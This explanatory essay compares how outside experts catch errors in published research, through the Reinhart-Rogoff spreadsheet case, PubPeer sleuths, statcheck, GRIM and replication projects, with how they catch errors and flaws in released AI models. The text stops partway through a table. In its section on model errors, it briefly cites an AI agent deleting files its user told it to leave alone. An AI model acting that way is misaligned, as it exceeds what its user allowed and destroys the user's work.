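# Public expert scrutiny after release as a way to detect AI model errors

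## How errors are found after publication and after release

Public expert scrutiny is when people outside an organisation check its work once that work is in use. In science, it begins when a journal publishes a paper and other researchers read it, rerun its calculations and report problems. For AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, it begins after release, when doctors, lawyers, mathematicians and independent researchers find mistakes that the developer's tests missed. Scientists have done this for far longer, so their experience is a sensible guide to what AI developers can expect from outside critics.

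A *model error* is an output or action of a released AI system that is wrong or outside what its developer intended. A *flaw* is a repeatable tendency to produce such errors under stated conditions. The two need different evidence. Suppose a chatbot gives a doctor the wrong dose for a child. One saved conversation is enough to prove that error. But if the chatbot gets the dose wrong whenever the doctor enters the child's weight in pounds, it has a flaw, and proving that takes many runs with the unit switched back and forth.

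Two other problems often draw the same complaint. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with software tools as well as writing text, may delete files that its user told it to leave alone. This is a model error even if everything the agent wrote was true, and the evidence is in the log of its actions. A developer may also publish a false claim about its model, such as a test score that nobody can reproduce. This is not a model error, because people wrote the claim. As with an error in a paper, the developer can fix it by changing a document.

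In *peer review*, a journal editor asks a few specialists to judge a manuscript before publication. They rarely rerun the calculations. *Post-publication review* is criticism by other researchers once the paper is out, in letters, rival papers or comment sites such as PubPeer. A critic can go further with a *reproduction*, which means reanalyzing the original data to check for the same numbers, or a *replication*, which means repeating the study with new data to check for the same result. Economists often call both "replication".

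If the critic is right, the editor has to choose a remedy. The editor should publish a *correction* if only a small part of the article is wrong and most results stand, according to *Responding to Suspected Research Misconduct*, guidance for editors from the publishing platform JAMS. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which writes guidelines for journals, advises editors to warn readers with an *expression of concern* when a concern is credible but they lack the information to decide. This notice can lead to no change, a correction or a retraction, or it can remain permanently, as Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* explains. A *retraction* is the journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper.

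Medical editors want retracted articles to stay public with a clear label (ICMJE, *Scientific Misconduct*). *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (Samsonau, 2026), an essay on how scientists work, instead describes retraction as removing the paper from the record entirely. But Samsonau is right about a gap between the remedies, as papers have no standard versioned correction to show that one section has changed and why.

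An error report goes through seven steps. Someone *notices* that a figure or an answer looks wrong, *verifies* that the mistake is real and not their own, and *reports* it to somebody who can act. The recipient *sorts* the report from duplicates, trivia and nonsense, and someone *decides* whether it is right and what to do about it. Then the people responsible *correct* the work and *credit* the finder. A report can easily fail at any of these steps, as a well-known case from economics shows.

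### A spreadsheet and a homework assignment

In January 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff presented a paper called "Growth in a Time of Debt". They grouped yearly data from 20 advanced economies by the ratio of public debt to GDP, a country's annual output. For 1946–2009, average growth was 2.8% a year when debt was between 60% and 90% of GDP, and −0.1% when it was above 90%. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending quickly took up the finding. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) point out in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* that US Congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan cited the paper as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth.

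A formula in the spreadsheet behind the paper should have averaged rows 30 to 49 but stopped at row 44, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, noticed a problem while doing homework for a course taught by Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, which required every student to rerun a published economics paper. He chose Reinhart and Rogoff's paper because it was getting a lot of attention and he doubted its finding, according to the BBC's *Reinhart, Rogoff... and Herndon*. He could not reproduce the published numbers and assumed that he had made a mistake.

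Herndon's teachers doubted him at first. Ash told him to sort out the problem, and Pollin pressed him for about a month before believing him, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their historical data online, but not the exact series, years and methods they had used, so nobody could settle the matter from the public files. Herndon asked them for the full documentation three times, according to Pollin's *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication of Reinhart and Rogoff* (2014). On 4 April 2013 Reinhart sent him the working spreadsheet, where he could see the missing rows.

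Herndon, Ash and Pollin posted their critique on 15 April. Besides the row error, it accused Reinhart and Rogoff of leaving out early postwar years that were available for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and of weighting the data badly. Reinhart and Rogoff had averaged each country's growth first and then given every country an equal vote, however many years it had spent above 90%. Herndon and colleagues worked out what each choice did to average growth in the high-debt group:

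| Calculation | Average growth above 90% debt |
|---|---|
| All data, every year counted equally | 2.2% |
| Row error only | 1.9% |
| Omitted years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight per country only | 1.9% |
| Row error and omitted years | 1.7% |
| Row error and equal country weights | 1.4% |
| Omitted years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a copying slip | −0.1% |

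The three problems have a large effect only in combination. Seven countries remained in the group, with average growth of 2.9% (Greece), 2.4% (Ireland), 1.0% (Italy), 0.7% (Japan), −7.9% (New Zealand), 2.4% (the UK) and −2.0% (the US). These figures add up to −0.5, so their average is about −0.1%. New Zealand's figure came from a single year, 1951, but counted for as much as 19 years of British data. It had also been copied wrongly, as the true value was −7.6%.

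The row error removed only Belgium from this average, which changed the result by about 0.3 percentage points. Of the other countries the error omitted, Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% in the period, and the years in which Australia and Canada did were already left out.

Nobody ranked the criticisms by importance before the public saw them. The row error was the easiest to explain, and it made the headlines. Retraction Watch covered it in *Influential Reinhart-Rogoff economics paper suffers spreadsheet error* (2013), while acknowledging that this was not a retraction. Pollin concedes that there would have been nothing of substance to discuss if the row error had been the only problem.

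The two sides also disagreed about how the critics had reported the errors, and neither could cite an agreed procedure. Reinhart and Rogoff complained that the critics had sent the paper to them and to journalists at the same time. Pollin replied that Ash had spoken to one blogger, and that Reinhart had already told Herndon, "By all means publish whatever results you have."

Reinhart and Rogoff were the first to judge the critique. In their technical reply, *Reinhart and Rogoff* (2013), they said that they had admitted the calculation error the night they received the critique, and "adamantly" denied the rest. They had some support on weighting. The econometrician James Hamilton saw no deep flaw in their method, and Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, argued that equal weights stop the peculiarities of one country from dominating. The critics also accepted that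 nineteen consecutive British years are not nineteen independent pieces of evidence. These arguments are reasonable as a general view of weighting, but they are a poor justification for an average in which one bad year in New Zealand had a seventh of the weight.

The correction came on 5 May 2013, three years after publication and 20 days after the critique. In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) confirmed that fixing the formula raised average growth in the high-debt group by 0.3 percentage points. When they also restored the missing New Zealand years, keeping their own weighting, the average rose to 2.0% with one historical series for that country, close to the critics' 2.2%, and to 1.0% with another. They still held that the paper's message survived, because they had always preferred the median, which an extreme year affects less. The median also varied with the choice of series, and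 growth above 90% debt was 0.4 points lower than in the next group down with one series and a full point lower with the other.

Reinhart and Rogoff thanked the three critics by name in the first paragraph of the errata, and Herndon gained his first academic publication.

The discovery seems to have owed more to chance than to a working system. Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern who runs a project that pays people to check published papers, cites the case in Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* and argues that "We cannot seriously rely on coincidental discovery of errors." The coincidences included a course with an unusual assignment, a student who happened to pick this paper, and teachers who eventually took his side against two eminent professors. A Google Scholar search in April 2013 found 538 works by other people that mentioned the paper, but its prominence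 had led to almost no checking of the spreadsheet cells.

Finding the error also depended on access to the data, which critics nearly didn't get. The economist Dean Baker had asked Reinhart for the paper's data in 2010. Rogoff wrote in a 2015 addendum that she did not answer because Baker's email had called her the junior author. The conference series that published the paper did not require authors to post their data. If Baker had received the spreadsheet that Herndon later got, someone might have found the missing rows about three years earlier. Herndon worked for months without the file and could show only that he could not match the published numbers. He and his teachers had a full critique online eleven days after he received it.

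### How a model differs from a paper

Herndon was checking material that did not change, an advantage that people who check AI systems lack. Every reader saw the same six-page paper, and the spreadsheet gave the same wrong average each time he opened it.

In the usual settings, a language model picks each fragment of text at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on another. If a flaw shows up in a fraction *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A flaw that appears 2% of the time has only a 33% chance of showing up in 20 runs, and it takes about 150 runs to raise that chance to 95%. A developer who reruns a complaint 20 times and sees nothing wrong has therefore learned little about whether the flaw exists.

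The model may also have changed in the meantime. A developer can retrain it, rewrite the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation or adjust a filter without changing the product name or telling anyone. A critic who reruns an old question a month later may therefore be testing a different system. If the error doesn't recur, the developer may have fixed it, or the new run may be among the 98% in which it doesn't appear. Samsonau considers open software the better model for science because its public history records every change, who made it and why. Users of a commercial chatbot can get repairs as quickly as users of software do, but without that history.

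Two users of an AI model also do not see the same text, because each answer depends on how the user worded the question, what came earlier in the conversation, which files the user attached and which settings were on. A reader of a paper can simply refer the editor to a table on the third page, but a doctor who reports a bad answer from a chatbot has to include the exchange that produced it. This is why proposals for flaw reports, the structured accounts a developer needs to reproduce a flaw, ask for so much detail.

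Errors in published papers and released models differ most in how they spread. The mistake in "Growth in a Time of Debt" was in one spreadsheet and spread through people who cited the result, whereas a flaw in a model produces new errors every time its conditions recur, for users who have no connection to one another. *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a proposal for outside reporting. In it, Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, refers to systems reaching "hundreds of millions of people at a time." His co-author Ruth Appel adds that flaws are often transferable, meaning that a flaw in one system can turn up in others with similar training data or a similar design.

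### Testing, monitoring and outside scrutiny

Even harder testing before release can miss rare flaws. If a flaw appears in one of every 10,000 conversations on some medical topic, a developer that tests 1,000 such conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. Over 100 million such conversations after release, the same flaw would produce about 10,000 wrong answers. Testing before release is the only check that lets the developer hold the model back, but it covers only the questions testers thought of, on a version few people have used. According to the Stanford HAI article, companies' in-house teams and pre-approved contractors are inadequate for the range of real-world risks, and many flaws come to light only once millions of people are using a system.

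After release, a developer can also monitor its own service by searching conversations and agents' logs for signs of problems. This gives it many more examples than its testers had, but often no correct answers to check them against. An invented court case in a legal memo looks much like a real one until somebody checks it, and a user who believed the memo has no reason to complain. The developer also has little incentive to search its logs for evidence against its own published claims.

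A lawyer who knows the case law can tell that a precedent cited by a model does not exist without seeing the developer's logs or asking permission. Outsiders are better placed than Herndon was in that respect, because anyone with an account can ask the model the same question 150 times. But without the developer's records, they cannot tell how many other people received the same false precedent, which version of the model produced it, or whether the developer has already changed something. On those questions, they are in the position Herndon was in before 4 April 2013, when he could not reproduce the published result and was waiting for a reply to his email asking for the spreadsheet.

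## Who finds errors in published papers

Herndon eventually got the authors' spreadsheet, but most people who check published papers have to work from what the journal printed. Many of them post their findings on PubPeer, which opened in October 2012. People who regularly search published papers for errors or fraud, often as volunteers, are known as *sleuths*.

### How PubPeer works

PubPeer accepts comments on any publication with a standard identifier such as a DOI, the permanent code that publishers give an article. According to PubPeer's *Frequently asked questions*, commenters can sign their names, stay anonymous or use a pseudonym that the site picks at random from the names of living things. Someone who has never published can ask the staff for an account.

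About 90% of PubPeer comments are anonymous, according to an estimate by its creators in the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. A junior researcher who criticises a professor may later need that professor's support for a job. The US National Institutes of Health ran a similar service, PubMed Commons, which accepted only signed comments from researchers with papers in the PubMed index. It closed the service in 2018 for lack of interest while PubPeer kept growing, as the blog Science Surf points out. This is only a loose comparison of anonymous and signed commenting, because PubMed Commons also restricted who could join.

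Wager and Veitch's *The Role of PubPeer Comments in Alerting Editors to Serious Problems* adds a little more evidence. It sorted 177 comments on research articles in BMC Medicine, The BMJ and The Lancet from 2013 to 2016. PubPeer had copied 60% of them from PubMed Commons, so many were signed. Commenters signed 26 of the 29 comments about methods but only two of the seven about fraud or plagiarism. Although seven is a tiny sample, the result fits the idea that people will sign a disagreement about methods but not a hint of fraud.

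PubPeer's main rule is that a comment may contain only "Facts, logic and publicly verifiable information." A commenter can point out that two figures contain the same photograph, but can't write that a friend in the laboratory saw dirty glassware. The rule lets readers check a comment without trusting whoever wrote it. It also excludes much of what insiders know, since PubPeer considers personal knowledge only from signed accounts, case by case. PubPeer also forbids allegations of misconduct and guesses about motives.

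PubPeer's moderators read anonymous comments and those from new pseudonyms before they appear, which can take a week. They check for evidence, relevance and a polite tone, and reject comments that are obviously wrong. Beyond that, they do not judge the science. PubPeer says it lacks the resources, and that settling many disputes would take original data that outsiders usually cannot get. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop checked 345 comments about papers from UK universities and found that all of them followed the guidelines, but a comment can do so and still be mistaken.

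PubPeer emails the authors when somebody comments on their paper, and they can reply from a signed account. The thread stays up even if the reply is convincing. Few authors seem to reply. In Wager and Veitch's sample, they answered comments on four of 99 research articles. Journals can also sign up for an email whenever somebody comments on one of their papers.

### Comments before retractions

In November 2026 PubPeer opened a public dashboard that shows over half a million comments. It also shows that 20,784 papers had comments before a journal retracted them, with a median of 10 months between the first comment and the retraction (Retraction Watch, *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?*, 2026). Another 12,000 papers had comments before they were corrected.

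The same article gives the number of retractions since PubPeer's launch as 59,843. Dividing one figure by the other gives 35%, but this is only a rough guide because the 59,843 comes from the separate Retraction Watch Database, and the two sources may not include the same retractions.

Bishop read the comments on a smaller sample of papers herself for *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026). She started from the Problematic Paper Screener, a public list of over 134,000 "annulled" papers, meaning those publishers had retracted, removed or withdrawn. She kept the 800 that had at least 100 citations and had been annulled between 2021 and 2025. Many PubPeer comments only note that a paper was retracted, so she recorded whether each paper's first comment came before or after its annulment. She had expected earlier comments on 10–20% of the papers and found them on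 58%.

A sceptic could argue that sleuths are good at getting papers retracted whether or not they are right. Bishop answers that journals are reluctant to retract, because retracting takes work, hurts their reputation and may bring legal threats. That is a fair defence of the comments in her sample, but she began with papers that had already been retracted, so her figures don't cover comments that didn't lead to a retraction.

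Two studies that started from comments on papers got very different results. Wager and Veitch judged that only 7% of the comments in their three clinical journals raised problems that might need action from the journal. In *The landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA*, Lou, Zhou and colleagues studied a branch of molecular biology with many known fakes. Of 100 papers they picked at random from those with comments but no retraction, 95 had drawn concerns about image manipulation, invented data, ethical approval or patient consent. Neither study established whether the critics were right, but the gap suggests that a single figure for how serious PubPeer comments are would not mean much.

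A PubPeer comment that precedes a retraction didn't necessarily cause it. The editor may have heard about the problem from a co-author, a university or a private email. This seems to have happened in Wager and Veitch's sample, where journals had issued three corrections and two expressions of concern without knowing about the PubPeer posts. The comment may also concern a different fault from the one that led to the retraction, and Bishop's coding recorded only which came first. Sleuths may also have prompted some of the other 42% by writing privately to editors, since those messages don't appear on PubPeer. To establish cause, a study would have to compare each retraction notice with the earlier comments and ask the editor where the first warning came from.

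Bishop also counted who had commented first on each paper. The ten most prolific names were each first on between 9 and 50 papers, and together they accounted for 27% of the whole sample, or about 216 papers. That is nearly half of the roughly 464 papers with an earlier comment. The true concentration may be higher, because some people use a new pseudonym for every post.

Ten commenters did an impressive amount of work, but it is uncomfortable for science to depend on so few people. If a few of them lose interest, the number of reports will fall even though the number of errors has not. A publisher that counted reports could easily mistake this for an improvement, and so could an AI developer that relied on a handful of enthusiastic experts. The volunteers also decide what gets checked. Lou and colleagues report a comment rate of 5.92% for non-coding RNA papers, compared with 0.27% across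 all disciplines. Much of that gap is probably because the non-coding RNA papers are worse, but some of it may be because people who are good at spotting copied images choose to look there.

A small group is also easy to pressure. *36 Preprints Withdrawn* (Bik, 2026) describes an author called Edward Mason who had apparently published nothing on research integrity before 2026. By 2 December, his ResearchGate profile listed 143 items, many questioning the expertise, independence or finances of sleuths, including Bik. The preprint server SSRN had marked all 36 of his manuscripts there as withdrawn by late November. Some sleuths have also faced lawsuits over their work.

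### What sleuths look for

Much of the evidence in biology is pictures, such as photographs of cells or of the dark bands that show which proteins a sample contains. Sleuths look for the same picture used for two different experiments, perhaps rotated or cropped. PubPeer asks commenters for marked-up copies as proof. It also warns them to rule out innocent explanations first. Photographs of neighbouring bits of tissue can overlap, and two panels from the same experiment can properly share a control.

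Images are the main concern in the fields that sleuths watch most closely. Commenters raised concerns about images in 4,634 of the 6,491 non-coding RNA papers that had comments but no retraction. Sleuths have probably missed many image problems even in these fields. Lou and colleagues ran an automated image checker on 325 papers that had neither a comment nor a retraction, and it flagged 124 of them (38%) for suspected duplication. They had picked a cluster of papers with suspiciously similar abstracts, so the rate for the whole field is presumably lower, and the flagged images would still need checking to confirm duplication.

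Odd wording is another clue. People who copy a text sometimes swap in synonyms to get past plagiarism detectors, which produces what sleuths call *tortured phrases*. Retraction Watch reported that IOP Publishing had retracted nearly 100 conference papers over such phrases, including one in which "smart grids" and "smart homes" had become "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes". Readers can also look up the references. A 2025 article in a pharmacy journal criticised PubPeer as open to misuse, and PubPeer users soon found that five of the article's references did not seem to exist.

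The program *statcheck* searches a paper for significance tests and checks their p-values. A psychology paper typically reports a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the design and often the sample size) and a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. Statcheck recalculates the p-value from the first two numbers and compares it with the reported one. It labels a mismatch an *inconsistency*, or a *gross inconsistency* if the new value changes the statistical conclusion. *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* cites, for comparison, figures showing that 49.6% of primary studies had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had a gross one.

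Many of these mismatches may be harmless. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* describes a paper that reported a chi-squared statistic of 9.8 with 120 degrees of freedom and a p-value of .002. The recalculated p-value is 1, which would make the result far from significant. But the same statistic with one degree of freedom does give .002, so the authors may have written the sample size where the degrees of freedom belonged.

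statcheck can also only check what it can read. In the same study it found usable results in 174 of 220 papers, because the rest reported their tests incompletely or not in the standard format of the American Psychological Association. Validation studies put its sensitivity above 83% and its specificity above 96%, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*. That sounds very accurate, but the philosophy papers contained about 15 tests each. If 4% of correct results triggered a false alarm, independently of one another, a flawless paper with 15 tests would have a 46% chance of at least one. Someone still has to read the paper before accusing anybody of a mistake.

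The GRIM test (for "granularity-related inconsistency of means") needs only a pocket calculator. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, introduced it with a made-up study in which 28 people have a soft drink and then rate, from 1 to 7, how far they believe that pigs can fly. The reported average is 5.19. Every answer is a whole number, so the 28 answers must add up to a whole number as well. Since 5.19 × 28 = 145.32, the only candidates are 145 and 146:

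- 145 / 28 = 5.179, which rounds to 5.18
- 146 / 28 = 5.214, which rounds to 5.21

No set of answers can give 5.19, so the study contains a mistake somewhere, and a reader can prove it without seeing the data.

The test works because an average of 28 whole numbers can have only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of digits after the decimal point. A randomly mistyped average therefore has about a 72% chance of being impossible. That chance drops to 25% with 75 people, and to zero with 100 or more, because every pair of digits can then occur. Averaging over several questions reaches this limit with fewer people, since 25 people who each answer five questions count as 125 people. The test is more likely to flag a paper that contains several errors. If six averages from groups of 75 are all wrong, there is an 82% chance that at least one is impossible.

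Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. Only 71 had suitable numbers, and 36 of those contained at least one impossible average. They requested the data behind the 21 most worrying articles and got enough to check nine, all of which had reporting errors. Most of the causes were mundane, such as a misreported sample size or participants who had skipped a question. One team had used an Excel formula that covered the wrong cells, as Reinhart and Rogoff had. In one case, Brown and Heathers found a supposed inconsistency only because they had misread the article.

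An impossible average usually points to carelessness and rarely to dishonesty, as *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, also concludes. It may also have little effect on the result. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a review of animal studies of an arthritis drug, found potential GRIM inconsistencies in seven of the 11 studies it could test, but excluding those seven barely changed its overall estimates.

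*The Sherlock Holmes of Science Sleuths?* (Neuroskeptic, 2026) describes an unusual anonymous PubPeer comment on a brain-imaging paper in Nature Biomedical Engineering. The commenter extracted the plotted points from the PDF and matched them to the output of a common random-number generator with the starting value 42. The values were in the same order, and the correlation was at least 0.999999996 in each of 16 groups. Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous blogger, concluded that the data in the figure were fake and that the commenter was probably an insider. If so, the insider got around PubPeer's rule against anonymous comments based on inside knowledge by turning what they knew into a calculation that anyone can repeat.

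All these methods check the paper itself for repeated images, phrases no specialist would write, or inconsistent numbers. They miss errors that leave the paper internally consistent. If a laboratory mislabels its samples but analyses them correctly, GRIM and statcheck will find nothing. A careful fraudster can also pass GRIM by inventing individual answers and calculating real averages from them. GRIM could not have tested the growth figures in "Growth in a Time of Debt" either, because growth rates are not whole numbers. The errors that sleuths find are therefore unrepresentative of the errors that exist, and come disproportionately from biology papers with photographs and psychology papers with small groups.

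### Fraud is outgrowing correction

Sleuths increasingly face organised opponents. A *paper mill* is a business that mass-produces poor or fabricated papers and sells them to researchers who need publications. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared the growth of suspected paper-mill products, collected from experts' lists, with the growth of corrective efforts. The last column below shows the growth over six years that each doubling time implies.

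| Type of paper | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| All publications | 15 years | 1.3 times |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 3.2 times |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 3.5 times |
| Suspected paper-mill products | 1.5 years | 16 times |

Suspected paper-mill products already outnumber retractions each year, and Richardson and colleagues project that they will soon outnumber papers with PubPeer comments. One of the study's co-authors told Retraction Watch that efforts to fight this kind of fraud are not keeping up with it.

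The growth rates are uncertain because they include only suspected fakes, and that number may be rising partly because more people are looking or their tools have improved. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that experts think most paper-mill products remain undetected. A doubling time of 18 months also cannot last, because fakes would soon make up the entire literature.

Their evidence that few known problems get corrected does not depend on the trend. Using reports on PubPeer, they linked 2,213 papers that shared images with other papers, in clusters of up to 622. They argue that sharing images in this way implies the studies did not happen as described. Sleuths had already published the evidence, but journals had retracted only 34.1% of the papers.

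Sleuths may also be able to use the clusters to search more efficiently. Papers that shared images tended to come out around the same time and from the same publishers, as one would expect if a mill placed them in batches. At the journal PLOS ONE, Richardson and colleagues flagged 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30.2% of those it later retracted. That concentration is partly a result of how the editors were chosen, because an unusual number of retractions was one of the reasons for flagging them. Even so, once a sleuth has confirmed one fake, other papers that share its images or editor are much better to check next than papers picked at random from the journal.

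## Estimating the errors that nobody reports

Checking the most suspicious papers first is a sensible way for sleuths to search, but it can't show how common errors are. Nobody records how many papers sleuths read and found sound, or how many mistakes they overlooked.

Complaints about an AI model have the same problem. The number of reports depends on how many answers the model gave, how many were wrong, and how many of the errors people noticed and reported. Suppose a model answers a million questions about medicines in a month and its developer receives 200 valid reports. If users report 2% of errors, then 10,000 answers were wrong, an error rate of 1%. If they report only 0.2%, the same 200 reports imply 100,000 wrong answers, an error rate of 10%.

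Estimating an error rate requires choosing the material before knowing whether it contains errors, checking all of it, and measuring how many errors the checkers miss. Scientists have done many such checks in the past decade, but have rarely measured how many errors the checkers missed.

### Large checks of published papers

The best-known early attempt is *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), in which the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. The main result was statistically significant (by convention, a p-value below 0.05) in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications.

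SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, has since done the same for a much wider range of subjects, including economics, education and sociology. It sampled claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). One team ran replications, another ran reproductions, and a third tested *robustness*, which is whether a result holds when other analysts make different but reasonable choices with the same data.

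The Institute for Replication organises researchers to recheck published work. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's first 110 checks, which covered newer papers from 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Most teams picked a paper from a short list. Only 3.6% said they chose one because they doubted its main results, so the sample was not selected mainly for suspect papers, though it was not random either.

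| Check | Project | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, new data | SCORE | 164 | 49% of papers replicated |
| Same data, same analysis | SCORE | 143 | 54% matched precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Same data, same analysis | Institute for Replication | 110 | 85% reproduced |
| Same data, other reasonable analyses | SCORE | 100 | 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion |
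| Same data, other reasonable analyses | Institute for Replication | 110 | 72% of significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction |
| Search for coding errors | Institute for Replication | 110 | errors in about 25% of papers |

The 49% in the first row depends heavily on what counts as success. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, counted a replication as successful if the new result was significant and showed the same pattern as the original. They also tried 12 other criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure came from pooling the old and new data, so the original positive result counted towards its own confirmation. The lowest came from requiring the original effect to fall within the range of values that fitted the new data. Under that criterion, a replication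 can fail because it found a much larger effect than the original.

Access to data and code probably explains much of the difference between 54% and 85% for rerunning the same analysis. The SCORE team could get data for only 24% of the 600 papers it assessed, so Herndon's trouble in obtaining a spreadsheet was typical. Results matched precisely in 77% of cases when authors had shared both data and code, but in only 11% when the team had to rebuild the data set from public sources. The Institute for Replication worked with journals that enforce sharing, and Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues warn that their 85% may be an optimistic upper bound.

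The 25% in the last row is the closest figure here to an error rate. These were real mistakes in the code, such as large numbers of duplicated observations or a mislabelled variable for who received the treatment under study. A paper with such a mistake can still pass a reproduction, because faulty code gives the same wrong number every time it is run. Not all of the mistakes affected the papers' conclusions.

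Even 25% is probably too low, as Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues acknowledge. Their teams may have missed some errors, and many authors had not shared the raw data or the code that cleaned it. More experienced teams also found fewer results to be robust, which suggests that less experienced teams overlooked problems.

### Why a failed replication may not mean an error

A replication can fail even if nobody made a mistake in the original study, so the 49% does not mean that half of these papers were wrong.

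One reason is chance, because a replication can easily miss a real but weak effect. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues used large samples, and their median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one in the original paper. But the original effect may have been overestimated. Journals prefer significant results, and a small study of a weak effect will usually reach significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study with 545 participants, the median for the replications, has only about a 65% chance of a significant result.

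A replication also differs from the original in ways that may matter. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues describe a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its example. Somebody repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about, and people can reasonably disagree about that. The team repeating the study can also make mistakes.

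A successful replication doesn't prove the original right, either. If both studies use the same faulty questionnaire, they may reach the same wrong conclusion. Replication rates are therefore good evidence of how far to trust a typical finding, but a poor measure of how many papers contain mistakes, which someone has to estimate by checking papers directly.

### Paying people to look

In February 2024, Malte Elson, Ian Hussey and Ruben Arslan started Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research (ERROR), a project to find errors in psychology research. They modelled it on bug bounties, in which software companies pay people who report faults. One of its aims is to measure how common different types of error are, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page. The university is providing 250,000 Swiss francs until January 2028, and the team plans 100 reviews.

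The project picks widely cited papers published since 2015 and asks the authors for permission, because only they can hand over the data and code. A reviewer then checks the code, statistics and citations. Nature reported in August 2024 that reviewers get up to 1,000 francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that grows with the seriousness of the errors they find. Authors get 250 francs for sharing their data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

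A clean review therefore costs up to 1,500 francs. The budget allows 2,500 francs per paper before other expenses, so the project could not often afford its top bonus.

Getting permission has been harder than finding the money. By August 2024 the team had selected 134 papers and had permission for 17 of them (13%). Few of the other authors replied. Some said that the data had disappeared or that the law did not let them share it. Reviewers are also scarce, because the work takes a lot of technical skill and the people who have it are often PhD students or postdocs with careers to protect.

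The low consent rate seriously limits how well ERROR can measure how common errors are. Authors who let a stranger go through their code are probably more careful than average, or at least more confident. If ERROR finds few mistakes in their papers, that will be weak evidence about the other 117.

By then the project had published one review, in May 2024, and expected to post three more that September. To reach 100 in four years, it needed to publish about one every two weeks. The first paper reviewed was a 2018 study on how to set up experiments in which people must hold back a response, by Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa. Wessel, who had been at college with Elson, told The Transmitter (*Bounty hunting for blunders*) that he offered a paper he had written alone so that no former student would suffer if it contained a massive error.

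The reviewer, Stanford psychologist Russell Poldrack, concentrated on the part of the paper that summarised earlier research. He checked 10% of the studies it covered and found a coding mistake in one figure, some overlooked papers and some values that Wessel had copied incorrectly. None of these errors changed the results. Wessel then asked his trainees to recheck all the studies. They found more mistakes but also made new ones. The journal's editor decided the errors did not need a correction.

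Wessel then wrote a simulation to estimate what everybody had missed. It gave a 96% chance that at least one error remained in his data set after the review. If errors occur independently of one another, that corresponds to an average of about three. A large data set can contain three miscopied numbers without any effect on its conclusions.

The Transmitter gives a different figure from Wessel, a 52% chance that he and one of his trainees had both made the same error and never caught it. That figure seems to describe a narrower event. Two people who copy the same number can find most slips by comparing results, but if both misread it the same way, their results agree and neither has reason to look again.

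### Using the overlap between two reviewers

Comparing the errors two reviewers found can show roughly how many they both missed. Biologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose a set of papers contains *N* errors. The first reviewer finds *n₁* of them and the second, working separately, finds *n₂*, with *m* errors on both lists. The second reviewer has found a fraction *n₂*/*N* of all the errors, but nobody knows *N*. However, the first reviewer's list is a set of real errors on which to test the second reviewer, who found *m* out of *n₁*. If those errors are no easier or harder for the second reviewer than the rest, the two fractions should be about the same:

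*m* / *n₁* = *n₂* / *N*, and therefore *N* = *n₁* × *n₂* / *m*

Say the first reviewer finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 12 in common. The second reviewer has found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If the second reviewer's 30 errors are also 30% of all the errors, the total is 100. Together the reviewers have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, so they have missed about 42.

The estimate is rough because it depends on a small number of shared errors. With 10 shared errors the estimate would have been 120, and with 15 it would have been 80. A standard formula for small samples gives a 95% interval of about 65 to 129.

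A bigger problem is that some errors are easy for everyone. Imagine 100 errors, of which 50 are easy and 50 are hard. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of spotting an easy one and a 20% chance of spotting a hard one. On average, this happens:

| | Errors | Each reviewer finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|
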